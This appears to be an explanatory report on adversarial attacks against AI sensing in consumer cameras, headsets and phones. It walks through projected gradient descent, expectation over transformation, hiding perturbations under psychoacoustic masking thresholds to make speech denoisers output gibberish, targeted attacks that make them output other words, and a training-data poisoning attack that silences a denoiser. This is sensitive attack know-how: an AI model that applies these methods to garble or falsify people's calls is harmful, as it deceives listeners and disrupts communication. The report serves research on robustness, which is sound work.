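# Adversarial robustness of AI sensing in consumer audio and video devices

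## What do the AI models in cameras, headsets and speakers do, and what counts as an attack?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep working when someone alters its input to make it fail. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, early cases of this problem date to 1988 and cases in spam filters to 2004, and researchers found around 2013 that slight changes to an image can make deep neural networks mislabel it.

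Similar networks now run in webcams, phones, headsets, earbuds and smart speakers, where they find faces, follow people, remove noise and recognise speech. Their inputs are measurements of light and sound from a room, so anyone who can play a sound there or hold something in front of the lens can change those inputs without breaking into the device. Whether the change does harm depends on what happens between the sensor and the model, so this section starts with the two processing chains.

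### The camera

Auto-framing means automatically cropping, zooming or turning a camera to keep people in the picture. In the iPhone 17, for example, the front camera has a square image sensor behind a lens with a 95-degree field of view, which takes in much more of the room than a call needs, according to Apple's *Support the Center Stage front camera in your iOS app*. The device processes the sensor's readings into a picture, then runs a detector (a neural network that marks where the faces are) on it. For photographs, the system periodically recommends an aspect ratio and a zoom factor based on face and gaze detection, which an app can apply or ignore. In video calls, the system adjusts the framing itself and gives the app finished frames to display, encode and transmit. According to Apple's *Use Center Stage to keep you centred in the camera frame*, the frame expands when the detector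 finds a face at its edge.

A tracker usually runs between detection and framing. It links the face in one frame to the same face in the next, so the picture doesn't jump every time the detector misses. Apple's two pages describe the detection and the resulting picture, but the tracker is an inference from how such systems generally work.

Windows laptops process video in a similar order. Microsoft's *Windows Studio Effects Overview* describes a feature that detects a person and crops or zooms to keep them in frame. It runs on a neural processing unit, a chip designed for AI computation, and always comes last in the camera's processing chain, after anything the laptop's manufacturer has added. Once the user switches it on, it applies by default to every app that uses the camera, including apps that weren't designed to use it. If the detector misses a face, the framing is therefore wrong in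 all of those apps, and the other person on a call sees only the cropped picture.

### The microphone

A microphone delivers a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second for speech. Many systems cut this list into short overlapping frames and calculate how much energy each frame holds at each frequency. This calculation is a short-time Fourier transform, and it produces a grid of time against frequency called a spectrogram. A neural network called a speech denoiser then estimates which part of the sound is voice and removes the background noise. Its output goes into a call or into a speech recogniser, which turns it into text.

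Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, write the input as

$$x = r * (y + b)$$

where $y$ is the clean speech, $b$ is the background noise, and $r$ is the room impulse response, a record of how the room echoes a single click. The star stands for convolution, the operation that applies those echoes to a sound. The denoiser is a function $f$ that takes in the waveform $x$ and gives back a waveform of the same length, as close to $y$ as it can manage. (Some denoisers try only to remove $b$ and leave the echo in.) A denoiser can work on the waveform directly or on the spectrogram, and the four open-source models that Schwarzer and colleagues attacked include both kinds.

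Consumer products offer the same function under other names, such as Microsoft's Voice Focus and the iPhone's Voice Isolation. Apple's *Use Voice Isolation, Wide Spectrum or Automatic Mic Mode on your iPhone* describes Voice Isolation as a setting that prioritises the user's voice and blocks ambient noise. MacRumors adds that it uses machine learning to separate the voice from the noise and that it also works in ordinary phone calls. None of these descriptions links the products' networks to the open-source ones, so we can only infer from an attack on an open model how a phone would behave.

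Speech denoising is different from active noise cancellation (ANC), though people often confuse them, partly because one earbud can do both. A speech denoiser removes noise from what other people hear, while ANC quiets what the wearer hears by playing sound of opposite phase into the ear. Apple's *AirPods Pro* page describes an outward-facing microphone that picks up external sound, which the earbud counters with "equal anti-noise", and a second microphone that picks up sound inside the ear. On a page about a later model, Apple separately describes voice enhancement algorithms that use the inward microphone to make the wearer's voice clearer on calls. The two also suit different sounds. According to Sennheiser's *What is Active Noise Cancelling*, ANC works best on repetitive low-frequency noise such as engine hum and less well on people talking.

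The main difference for an attacker is that the denoiser's output replaces the original sound, while ANC's output only adds to sound that reaches the ear anyway. If the denoiser outputs gibberish, the listener cannot hear the original instead.

### The vocabulary of attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model fail. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack tampers with the model's training. The rest of this report does not cover poisoning.

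Most evasion attacks can be classified partly by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can calculate exactly how the output responds to each part of the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's behaviour. NIST calls cases in between gray-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but lacks the weights. An attack transfers when a perturbation made for one model also works on another. This would let an attacker build the perturbation on a freely available network and use it against a closed product. Unlike NIST, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) uses "grey-box" for these transfer attacks.

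An attacker may want any wrong output (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong output (a targeted attack). For an image classifier $f$ and an input image $x$, Guesmi and colleagues write these as $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$ and $f(x+\delta) = t$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $t$ is the label the attacker chose.

These definitions don't fit a denoiser. Its output is a waveform, and almost any change to the input changes the waveform a little, so almost any perturbation meets the first condition. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore define the attack by degree. They choose a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, and the untargeted attacker looks for the $\delta$ that maximizes this loss among perturbations a listener wouldn't notice. A targeted attacker brings the output as close as possible to different speech of the attacker's choosing. A framing camera has the same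 problem because its output is a rectangle, so someone has to decide how far the crop must drift before it counts as a failure.

A universal perturbation works on many inputs. An attacker who wants to disturb live speech almost has to use one, because they don't have the audio beforehand.

Researchers usually define a "small" change by the number of pixels or samples changed ($L_0$), the overall Euclidean distance ($L_2$) or the largest change to any single pixel or sample ($L_\infty$). These don't measure what people see or hear, so audio researchers have turned to the masking threshold, the level below which a sound can't be heard because another sound hides it.

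### Why an attack is different from a bad room

Ordinary failures happen in bad conditions, as when a face detector misses a face in poor light or a denoiser garbles speech next to a vacuum cleaner. These conditions arise independently of the model's weights, and people can usually see or hear them. An adversarial perturbation is fitted to the model to make it fail, so it can work even when it is far weaker than the noise the model handles every day.

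The arithmetic behind this is simple for a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that an attacker who may change each of $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$ raises the score most by changing every input by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have average size $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$.

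Take five seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second, which makes 80,000 samples on a scale from −1 to 1. Let the weights have size 0.01 and let the attacker move each sample by 0.001, a thousandth of full scale. The score shifts by

$$0.001 \times 0.01 \times 80{,}000 = 0.8$$

If the score is the log-odds that a certain word is present, a shift of 0.8 is enough to raise the model's confidence from 40% to 60%.

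If each sample changes by the same amount as before but in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift in the score then grows with the square root of the number of samples, about 283, and comes to roughly 0.003. For random noise to typically move the score by 0.8, it would have to change each sample by about 0.28 of full scale, which is some 49 decibels louder than the chosen perturbation. An attack can therefore be much quieter than room noise with the same effect, though these figures hold exactly only for a model this simple.

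Goodfellow and colleagues also tested this with a network that reads handwritten digits. It misread 89.4% of adversarial images. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size made little difference, as two networks trained this way still misread 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on adversarial images reduced the error rate to 17.9%. This suggests that a headset denoiser's long training on café and traffic noise may not protect it against a deliberately designed perturbation.

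The linear account explains how small changes can add up, but researchers dispute whether it explains why real networks are vulnerable. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) calls it one of the most widely accepted explanations but notes that linear classifiers don't always suffer from adversarial examples, and that the examples that fool deep networks should look different from those that fool linear ones. One rival explanation is that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the right answer but that people don't perceive. Guesmi and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023 and found no consensus. Attackers don't need to know the cause, since the method below only needs the model's gradient.

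In the cases NIST has collected, most deliberate evasion outside the laboratory has so far been cruder than this. ID.me, an American identity-checking service, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. Attackers who got past a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had cropped, masked or blurred their images. These are evasion attacks too, although the attackers used no optimisation and made no particular effort to keep the changes small.

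### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find a perturbation with white-box access is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for images. In slightly adapted notation, one step is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{k} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right)\right)$$

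Here $x$ is the original input, $x^k$ the altered version after $k$ steps, $\theta$ the model's weights, $y$ the correct output, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size, and $S$ the set of perturbations the attacker allows. The procedure runs like this:

1. Fix $S$, for instance "no sample may change by more than 0.001", and start from the original input or from a random point within that limit.
2. Run the model on the current version and calculate the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives, for every sample, the direction of change that makes the output worse.
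3. Move every sample by $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project: wherever a sample has gone past the limit, put it back on the limit. This is what $\Pi$ stands for.
5. Repeat until the loss stops growing, then perhaps start again from another random point and keep the best result.

With a limit of 0.001 and a step of 0.0002, a sample that starts at its original value and always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after five steps. A sixth step would take it to 0.0012, so the projection returns it to 0.001. For a targeted attack, $y$ becomes the output the attacker wants, and each step moves in the direction that reduces the loss. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

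PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several test images and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, but conceded that some isolated, much higher peak might exist. A failed PGD attack is therefore evidence of robustness but not proof of it.

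Schwarzer and colleagues applied the method to speech. Their projection step works on the spectrogram and reduces any part of the perturbation that exceeds the masking threshold. They allowed about an hour on one data-centre graphics processor for each clip of at most ten seconds, which for two of the models meant 20,000 steps. An attacker using this method needs a recording, or at least a good guess at what somebody is about to say.

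### Expectation over transformation

Projected gradient descent (PGD) assumes that the model receives exactly the input the attacker computed. In practice, viewing angle and lighting change how a printed pattern appears in a camera image, and echoes change the sound a microphone records. Even minor changes like these often make perturbations from basic PGD stop working.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the changes inside the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for the altered input $x'$ that solves

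$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_{\mathrm{target}} \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

$T$ is a set of transformations, such as changes in rotation, distance, lighting and camera noise, and $t$ is one of them drawn at random. The first term rewards $x'$ when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer after the transformation. The second penalises visible differences between the transformed $x'$ and the transformed original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The program can't average over every possible transformation, so at each step it draws a new sample of them, computes the gradient through each one and uses the average gradient to update $x'$.

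The team tested this with a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern they had optimised so that a standard image classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs taken from a wide range of viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82, a turtle in 2 and something else in 16. A printed baseball patterned to be labelled an espresso was labelled one in 59 of 100 photographs. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. It processed each photograph separately, without a tracker, and the attackers had its weights.

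The wider the range of transformations a perturbation must work under, the larger it generally has to be, so an attacker who wants a pattern to work from everywhere in a living room usually has to use one that people can see.

In audio, the transformation is the room's effect on sound. An over-the-air attack reaches the device's microphone through a loudspeaker. This replaces $f(x+\delta)$ with $f(r*(y+b+\delta))$, so the perturbation picks up the same echoes as the speech. Schwarzer and colleagues simulated this with one known room response per attack. Averaging over many rooms, as EOT would, is harder, but an attacker who hasn't measured the room would presumably have to do it.

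### Who could attack, and from where

Guesmi and colleagues separate digital attacks, in which the attacker can edit the input pixel by pixel, from physical ones, in which the attacker controls the surroundings but not the sensor or the data it produces. The table divides attacks on consumer devices more specifically, based on the order of the stages in the two chains.

| Attacker | Can change | Can observe | What stands in the way |
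|---|---|---|---|
| Remote caller | The sound and picture sent into the call | The victim's cleaned voice and framed picture | No direct route into the victim's own denoiser or framing camera |
| Person or loudspeaker in the room | Sound arriving at the microphone | Little, unless also in the call | Echo, distance, and not knowing the next words |
| Object in view (print, clothing, screen) | Part of the light arriving at the lens | Nothing by itself | Angle, lighting, image processing |
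| Software on the device | Samples, frames or settings, depending on its permissions | Possibly the model file | The operating system's protections |

A remote caller has limited ability to attack the victim's denoiser, because it normally processes sound from the victim's microphone. The caller's voice reaches the denoiser only if the victim's loudspeaker plays it loudly enough for the microphone to pick it up, and calling software usually tries to cancel that echo. A model that processes the mixed audio of a meeting, such as an automatic transcriber, receives the caller's sound directly.

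The caller can, however, see the results. Black-box attacks that build a perturbation by trial and error require the attacker to choose inputs and see outputs, which a caller with an accomplice in the room could do. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but that figure comes from classifiers that anyone can query cleanly and repeatedly. Trial and error would be much harder during a live conversation.

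An attacker's physical position does not determine how much they know about the model. Someone who plays a sound in a café may have computed it at home with full white-box access, if the device uses an open-source model or if a perturbation computed on another model also works on the device's. Schwarzer and colleagues stress the open-source case because anyone can calculate gradients for a model with public weights. Their own simple attempts to transfer perturbations between denoisers failed. For a closed product, the attacker would have to extract the model from a purchased device or use black-box methods.

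Software on the device has the most direct access, but its effect on the detector depends on where it runs in the processing chain. On Windows, an ordinary app receives frames after Studio Effects has processed them, which is too late to mislead the detector. A manufacturer's driver runs earlier and could alter the frames the detector receives. However, Microsoft's control interface lets any application turn the effects on or off, so a malicious program could stop the camera from following someone by switching off auto-framing, without an adversarial perturbation.

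## How can hidden noise turn a speech denoiser's output into gibberish?

Speech denoisers remove unwanted sound from recordings, and engineers also use them to counter adversarial noise. Defences for voice conversion (software that makes one person's speech sound like somebody else's) mostly place a denoiser such as Demucs or MetricGAN+ in front of the model they protect, according to the survey *Degrading Voice* (2025). *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) describes denoisers trained specifically for this purpose on pairs of attacked and original recordings.

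Dong, Yan and Wang (2022), in *Adversarial Privacy Protection on Speech Enhancement*, wanted to stop phone apps from transcribing private conversations. They feared that a denoiser would remove any noise meant to fool the speech recogniser that came after it, so they attacked the denoiser itself. In a study published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Schwarzer and colleagues attacked denoisers under a much stricter limit on how audible the noise could be. Their noise reliably turned the output of three open-source denoisers into gibberish, and often did the same to a fourth.

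### Why the denoiser doesn't remove it

Training on ordinary noise doesn't prepare a denoiser for noise computed from its own weights. The way many denoisers produce their output also helps the attacker. As Schwarzer and colleagues describe them, Full-SubNet+, FRCRN and MP-SENet work on the spectrogram and output a ratio mask, which holds one complex number for each cell of the time-frequency grid. Multiplying the input by the mask gives the cleaned speech. A value near 1 keeps a cell and a value near 0 deletes it. The perturbation therefore only has to change the mask, which can then remove speech as well as noise, even if the perturbation itself is inaudible in the output. This is an inference from the architecture, and it doesn't cover Demucs, the fourth model, which computes a new waveform directly.

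The original expectation is still partly right, because denoisers seem to cope with faint noise unless it was computed for that particular denoiser. When Schwarzer and colleagues computed a perturbation for one denoiser and ran it through another, the speech came out about as clean as usual.

However, even a perturbation aimed at something other than the denoiser can survive denoising and have its intended effect. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) tested perturbations against speech tokenizers, models that turn speech into a sequence of discrete codes. After the recordings had passed through Demucs, the word error rate (WER) was still 97% for the speech recogniser Whisper and 43% for a second recogniser, VibeVoice-ASR. WER is the number of word substitutions, omissions and insertions divided by the number of words spoken. Image denoisers have a similar weakness. *Towards Adversarially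 Robust Deep Image Denoising*, by Yan, Zhang and colleagues, found existing ones vulnerable to perturbations that average to zero.

### Where the noise hides

Loud sounds hide quiet ones. While a tone at 1,000 Hz is playing, for example, people can't hear a much quieter one at 990 Hz. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard parts of a recording that people can't hear, and the attack puts its noise in those parts.

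Schwarzer and colleagues calculate the masking threshold almost exactly as the MP3 model does. They divide the audio into windows of 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds, with a new window starting every 16 milliseconds, and measure the energy in each window at frequencies about 31 Hz apart. A ten-second clip becomes a grid of roughly 625 windows by 257 frequencies, or about 160,000 cells. They then use the energy in each cell and its neighbours to calculate how loud an added sound could be in that cell before a listener noticed it.

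They also account for masking across time. A loud sound hides quieter ones for a short while after it and for a moment before it. The program models this masking as fading over 100 milliseconds after the sound and over 20 milliseconds before it, so a loud cell can raise the threshold in about six later windows but only one earlier one. When several thresholds apply to the same cell, the program uses the highest.

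Thresholds calculated this way are too high, since listeners in earlier studies could still hear attacks on speech recognisers that stayed below them. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore lower every threshold by 12 dB, which limits the perturbation in any cell to a quarter of the maximum amplitude that the masking model predicts to be inaudible.

To see how much the masking model contributes, the team attacked one clip on Demucs under several limits. With a plain limit on the size of the perturbation, they could do the same damage, but the noise was easier to hear because some of it fell where the speech didn't mask it. With frequency masking alone, they could lower the thresholds by only 8.4 dB without weakening the attack. Adding masking across time let them lower the thresholds by another 3.6 dB, at least on this clip.

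### What the attack maximises

The attacker also needs a number that says how bad the output is. Schwarzer and colleagues use short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), a computed score of how understandable speech is. STOI compares the output with the clean speech, frequency band by frequency band, over stretches of a little under half a second, and measures how closely the energy in the two rises and falls together. A score of 1 means a perfect match and a score near 0 means no relation. In the notation of the previous section, the attacker solves

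$$\max_{\delta \in D(x)} \; -\mathrm{STOI}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where $D(x)$ is the set of perturbations that stay under the lowered thresholds for the input $x$.

Mean squared error, the more obvious choice, is a poor guide to intelligibility because it depends heavily on timing. It is the average squared difference between the samples of the output and those of the clean speech. Delaying a 250 Hz tone by two milliseconds, half its period, lines up every peak with a trough. No listener would notice the delay, but it gives a squared error of four times the tone's power, while replacing the tone with silence gives an error equal to its power. In the team's experiments, attacks on mean squared error often produced a high error just by making the denoiser leave the background noise in, with the speech still understandable.

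Scores computed by neural networks failed as optimisation targets for a different reason. The team tried DNSMOS and NISQA, which rate speech quality, and Whisper's word error rate. All three worked reasonably well for judging a finished attack. But when the attack optimised against them, the denoiser's output became adversarial noise against the scoring network, and the score collapsed without the speech necessarily becoming harder to understand. STOI has no trained network to attack in this way. It is also free to use, unlike the older quality measure PESQ, for which the team couldn't get a licence.

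The search itself is projected gradient descent on STOI. After each step, the program computes the spectrogram $\tilde\delta$ of the perturbation and clips each cell, at time $\tau$ and frequency $\omega$, to its limit $\theta$:

$$\tilde{\delta}_{\tau,\omega} \leftarrow \tilde{\delta}_{\tau,\omega} \times \min\left(1,\; 10^{\left(\theta_{\tau,\omega} - \mathrm{PSD}(\delta)_{\tau,\omega}\right)/20}\right)$$

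PSD (power spectral density) here means the perturbation's level in that cell, in decibels. If the limit is 20 dB and the perturbation is at 26 dB, the factor is $10^{-0.3}$, about 0.5, so the program halves the amplitude in that cell. It leaves cells under the limit unchanged. The program repeats this thousands of times and keeps the version with the lowest STOI.

### Results on four denoisers

The team mixed clips of read English, each at least 15 words long, with background noise from five sources. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) ranged from −10 dB, where the noise is ten times as powerful as the speech, to 70 dB, where the speech is ten million times as powerful as the noise. They tested each level with and without room echo. In every setting, they attacked each model on the same 20 utterances, using about an hour of computing per attack.

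The table gives the change in STOI from the denoiser's input to its output. Without an attack, the average change is about +0.04, because the input was usually fairly intelligible already.

| Denoiser | Works on | Parameters (millions) | Change in STOI, perturbation made for this model | Change in STOI, perturbation made for another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demucs | Waveform | 33.5 | −1.08 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
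| FRCRN | Spectrogram | 10.3 | −0.99 | +0.05 to +0.06 |
| Full-SubNet+ | Spectrogram | 8.7 | −0.49 | +0.03 to +0.04 |
| MP-SENet | Spectrogram | 2.3 | −1.25 | +0.08 |

STOI can't exceed 1, so a drop of 1.08 puts Demucs's average output score below zero, and MP-SENet ends up at −0.25 or lower. These negative averages mean that the output's energy tends to be high where the speech is quiet and low where the speech is loud.

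The attack worked at every noise level, with and without echo. It worked even at 70 dB without echo, where there is practically no background noise and the speech itself has to mask the perturbation. The attack therefore doesn't require audio that the denoiser already handles poorly.

Model size made no clear difference either, since the largest and smallest models both failed badly. Full-SubNet+ did better than the rest, but mainly because its gradients grew so large that the attack became numerically unstable. Its result is therefore little evidence of how it would fare against another method. Results also varied a lot from clip to clip. In a separate run at 30 dB with echo, Full-SubNet+'s average drop was 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

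Because every attack had the same computing time, attacks on Demucs and Full-SubNet+ ran for 20,000 steps, while those on the slower FRCRN ran for only 5,000. To check that the comparison was fair, the team also tested all four models at 5,000 steps, and the ranking stayed the same.

### What listeners heard

The attack was designed to lower STOI, so a low STOI alone would be weak evidence that people couldn't understand the result. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore recruited 15 audio and multimedia researchers from an industrial laboratory as listeners. The test excluded Full-SubNet+ and lowered the masking thresholds by 16 dB, instead of the 12 dB used in the main experiments, to make the noise fainter.

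The participants first transcribed 18 five-second clips with common English words. Six were attacked recordings before denoising, six were attacked recordings after denoising, and six were denoised recordings without an attack. Participants understood almost nothing in the attacked recordings after denoising, but understood the other two kinds reasonably well. With 95% confidence, average word accuracy on attacked recordings was at least 46 percentage points lower after denoising than before it, and the gap between denoised recordings with and without an attack was about as large. These bounds account for chance differences between clips as well as between people, which matters because everyone heard the same clips. Only two of the attacked and denoised clips came from each denoiser, so the study supports the general finding much better than any comparison between denoisers.

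The second task was an ABX test, in which a listener hears two versions of a clip and says which one matches a third. Someone who hears no difference gets half right on average by guessing. Participants averaged 59% correct over 12 pairs. The one-sided 95% lower bound was 47.8%, so the result is compatible with pure guessing.

The result is also compatible with people hearing the noise some of the time. If a listener detects the difference in a share $p$ of trials and guesses in the rest, the expected accuracy is $0.5 + 0.5p$, so 59% corresponds to $p = 0.18$. If the uncertainty extends about as far upwards as it does downwards, accuracy could be around 70%, and detection around 40%. The team notes that a less conservative test might have found the difference significant, and that results varied considerably between people and clips. It is fair to call these perturbations hard to hear, but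 a test with 12 pairs and 15 people is too small to establish that they are inaudible.

On the other hand, the test gave listeners a good chance of noticing the perturbation. They work with sound, the team recommended headphones, and they could compare the altered and unaltered versions. On a call, only people in the room with the speaker could hear the perturbation directly, and they have no unaltered version to compare it with. The person at the other end hears the garbled output and would probably blame the connection.

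### Rooms in simulation

The attacks described so far add the perturbation directly to the audio file. To simulate an over-the-air attack, Schwarzer and colleagues passed the speech, background noise and perturbation through the same room impulse response.

Echoes make clipping difficult because the limit applies to the perturbation after the echoes, but the attacker chooses it before them, and a room's echoes generally can't be undone exactly. The team used an approximate inversion called Wiener deconvolution, gradient descent that reduces the total amount by which the echoed perturbation exceeds its limits, and a combination of the two. They also started with high thresholds and lowered them gradually. Even then, they could only use thresholds 6 dB below the masking model's values instead of 12, which left a slight but audible crackle in the speech. They expect listeners to take it for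 minor distortion in practice, but the listening study didn't test these clips.

With this allowance, the attack again ruined the output of every model except Full-SubNet+. Some of the room responses were synthetic, so the team repeated the experiment using only responses recorded in real rooms. STOI still fell by more than 0.4 when the background noise was at 30 dB SNR or louder. The attack was less reliable when the background noise was quieter. Allowing a louder perturbation helped the attack surprisingly little in the room experiments. The team suggests that echo may act as a partial defence by smearing the perturbation.

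The simulation favors the attacker, who is assumed to know the room response exactly. It also uses the same response for the speech and the perturbation, which implies that the loudspeaker is at the speaker's mouth and that the two sounds start at exactly the same time. A loudspeaker on the next table would have a different response. The simulation also leaves out the effects of real equipment, such as loudspeaker distortion, automatic volume control and audio compression. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that any of these could weaken the perturbation, and they did not play one through a real loudspeaker.

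### Transfer, and the earlier attack

The last column of the table shows that a perturbation made for one denoiser left the others working normally, which makes the attack harder for someone who doesn't have the target's weights. To make transfer more likely, the team computed perturbations against two versions of Demucs and tested them on a third. They also restored the thresholds to the masking model's full values, which allowed the perturbation to be four times larger in amplitude. The speech got somewhat worse, more so with noise and echo, but stayed intelligible. If an attack doesn't transfer between versions of the same model, a perturbation computed on Demucs is unlikely to work on the unknown network in a phone. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that a device could use this lack of transfer as a defense by switching between several denoisers at random.

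Earlier results from Dong, Yan and Wang (2023) are less reassuring. In *Adversarial Examples Protect Your Privacy on Speech Enhancement System*, they attacked two older denoisers, MetricGAN+ and SEGAN, using speech with heavy background noise (−8 to 8 dB SNR) and no echo. The attack used mean squared error but pushed the output towards silence, which largely avoids the timing problem because near-silent output is unintelligible whatever its timing. A speech recogniser's WER on the denoised speech reached 89%.

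In Dong and colleagues' preprint, perturbations made for SEGAN raised the WER by 53 percentage points on SEGAN and by 42 on MetricGAN+. Those made for MetricGAN+ raised it by 58 points on MetricGAN+ and by 20 on SEGAN. Dong and colleagues call this weak transfer and welcome it, because they want a friendly app to be able to process speech that a hostile one can't. But 42 points on a model the attacker never used is a large increase for anyone relying on the secrecy of a product's weights.

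Loudness probably explains much of the disagreement. Dong and colleagues limited the size of the perturbation but didn't use a masking model. They describe the result as "almost imperceptible" but report no listening test, and Schwarzer and colleagues class it as audible. The two studies also used different denoisers and noise levels, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Together, they suggest that an attacker without the weights may have to accept noise that people notice. Dong and colleagues also replaced one sentence with another. When Schwarzer and colleagues tried this, a listener could make out only a faint trace of the intended words.

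### What this means for a live call

In a live call, the attacker has to compute the noise before the words are spoken. An hour of computing for ten seconds of speech is 360 times too slow, but timing is a bigger obstacle than computing speed. The perturbation is fitted to one waveform and masked by it, so the two have to arrive together. A late perturbation could use only the masking that lingers after a loud sound, which fades within about 100 milliseconds in the study's model. The attacker's equipment would have to record the speech, compute a response and play it within that time.

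A universal perturbation would avoid this problem. Schwarzer and colleagues tried to build one under favourable conditions, with the same room and background noise for every utterance. To stay hidden under all the utterances, the perturbation had to stay within the lowest threshold that any of them set for each cell. Because a loud moment in one utterance can be a pause in another, little besides the shared background noise could hide the perturbation in practice. The resulting perturbations lowered output quality only slightly.

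How serious the attack is therefore depends on what the attacker knows beforehand:

- **Recorded speech.** A voice message, a podcast or a pre-recorded announcement gives the attacker the exact waveform and plenty of time. If the attacker can edit the file and knows which open-source denoiser will process it, the situation matches the main experiments closely.
- **Stock phrases.** Schwarzer and colleagues warn about evacuation orders and air-traffic clearances, where an attacker could prepare for a small set of known sentences. But people never say a sentence twice in exactly the same way, and the main attacks used the identical recording each time. A perturbation that works for every rendition of one phrase should be easier to make than a fully universal one. The study doesn't test this.
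- **Ordinary conversation.** The attacker knows neither the words nor their timing, and the hidden perturbations in this study don't work.

Software on the victim's computer could avoid the timing problem by briefly delaying the microphone signal before it reaches the denoiser. The attacker would still need a much faster method, and software with that much access could simply replace the audio with noise. The adversarial version would have one advantage, since audio recorded before denoising would sound normal.

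Attacks on speech recognisers face the same timing problem. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes slow offline optimisation as an obstacle in real-time voice communication, and two papers from 2026 try to overcome it. The attack in *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) transcribes the beginning of an utterance, in some tests the first two seconds, and has a language model predict the next words. A generator network trained in advance then produces the perturbation, so the attack doesn't need a long search for each clip. The perturbation is about 20 dB below the speech, or a tenth of its amplitude, but this limit on overall loudness doesn't guarantee that the speech masks it.

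*GhostPrefix* (2026) avoids the need for prediction by playing a short sound before the speech, which disrupts the recogniser whatever the person then says and whenever they start. A denoiser might be vulnerable to a similar attack, since all four models in the Schwarzer study have recurrent layers, which carry information from one moment to the next. But the effect might fade quickly because a denoiser keeps receiving new sound, whereas a recogniser produces text, and one early error can cause errors in the words that follow. Neither paper attacks a denoiser.

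A third paper from 2026, *Ouroboros*, attacks denoisers during training, so it isn't an evasion attack. Zhou, Huang and Yan (2026) altered 10% of the training examples so that the finished model would output silence whenever it received clean speech. The denoiser MP-SENet, trained this way, output silence for 96.7% of 60 phone recordings made in a quiet room. The attacker doesn't need to know the words or the room, but does need access to the training data.

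The biggest unknown in real calls is how a product's own denoiser would respond to the attack, since Schwarzer and colleagues tested no commercial products. To garble a stranger's phone call, an attacker would first need a way to attack that closed model, and would then have to solve the problems of timing and room acoustics. If a developer builds an open-source denoiser into a headset or hearing aid, the attacker no longer has to deal with a closed model, but the other two problems remain.

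## Can an attacker make a speech denoiser output different words?

A listener who hears gibberish knows that something has gone wrong, but would have no such warning from a clear sentence that the speaker never said. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) tried a targeted attack, which adds noise to a recording of one sentence so that the denoiser outputs another. The attack worked fairly well on two of the three types of denoiser they tested, but only with noise that people would probably notice.

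### Three ways to produce clean speech

The team trained all three denoisers on the same data and built them around the same neural network. They differ in how they get from the noisy spectrogram to the clean one.

- **Direct mapping.** The network computes a new complex number, which encodes loudness and phase, for every cell of the spectrogram. Nothing ties the output to what was in that cell before.
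- **Mask.** The network outputs a ratio mask to multiply the input by, like three of the denoisers in the previous section. The mask's real and imaginary parts both stay between −2 and 2, so it can amplify a cell by at most $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.8 times.
- **Diffusion.** The model, a version of SGMSE+, starts from the noisy spectrogram with extra random noise on top and works towards clean speech in 25 steps. At each step, the network estimates which direction leads to cleaner speech, and the program adds a little fresh noise. Two runs on the same recording therefore give different outputs.

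Makarov and colleagues argue that modern denoisers are vulnerable because they are expressive, meaning that they can turn an input into a wide range of outputs. A classical Wiener filter can't do this. It multiplies each cell by

$$G = \frac{\xi}{1+\xi}$$

where $\xi$ is the estimated ratio of speech power to noise power in that cell. Since $G$ lies between 0 and 1, the filter can only turn cells down. Suppose the attacker's sentence needs a magnitude of 0.5 in a cell where the recording has 0.01. The Wiener filter can output at most 0.01 and the mask about 0.028, but direct mapping can output the full 0.5. The attacker could add the missing energy to the recording, but then people would be more likely to hear it.

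The study's results only partly fit this argument. The mask model was almost as easy to attack as direct mapping, perhaps because background noise leaves some energy in most cells for the mask to use. The diffusion model, which can generate speech, was the hardest to attack. The team didn't attack a Wiener filter, so its safety is an inference.

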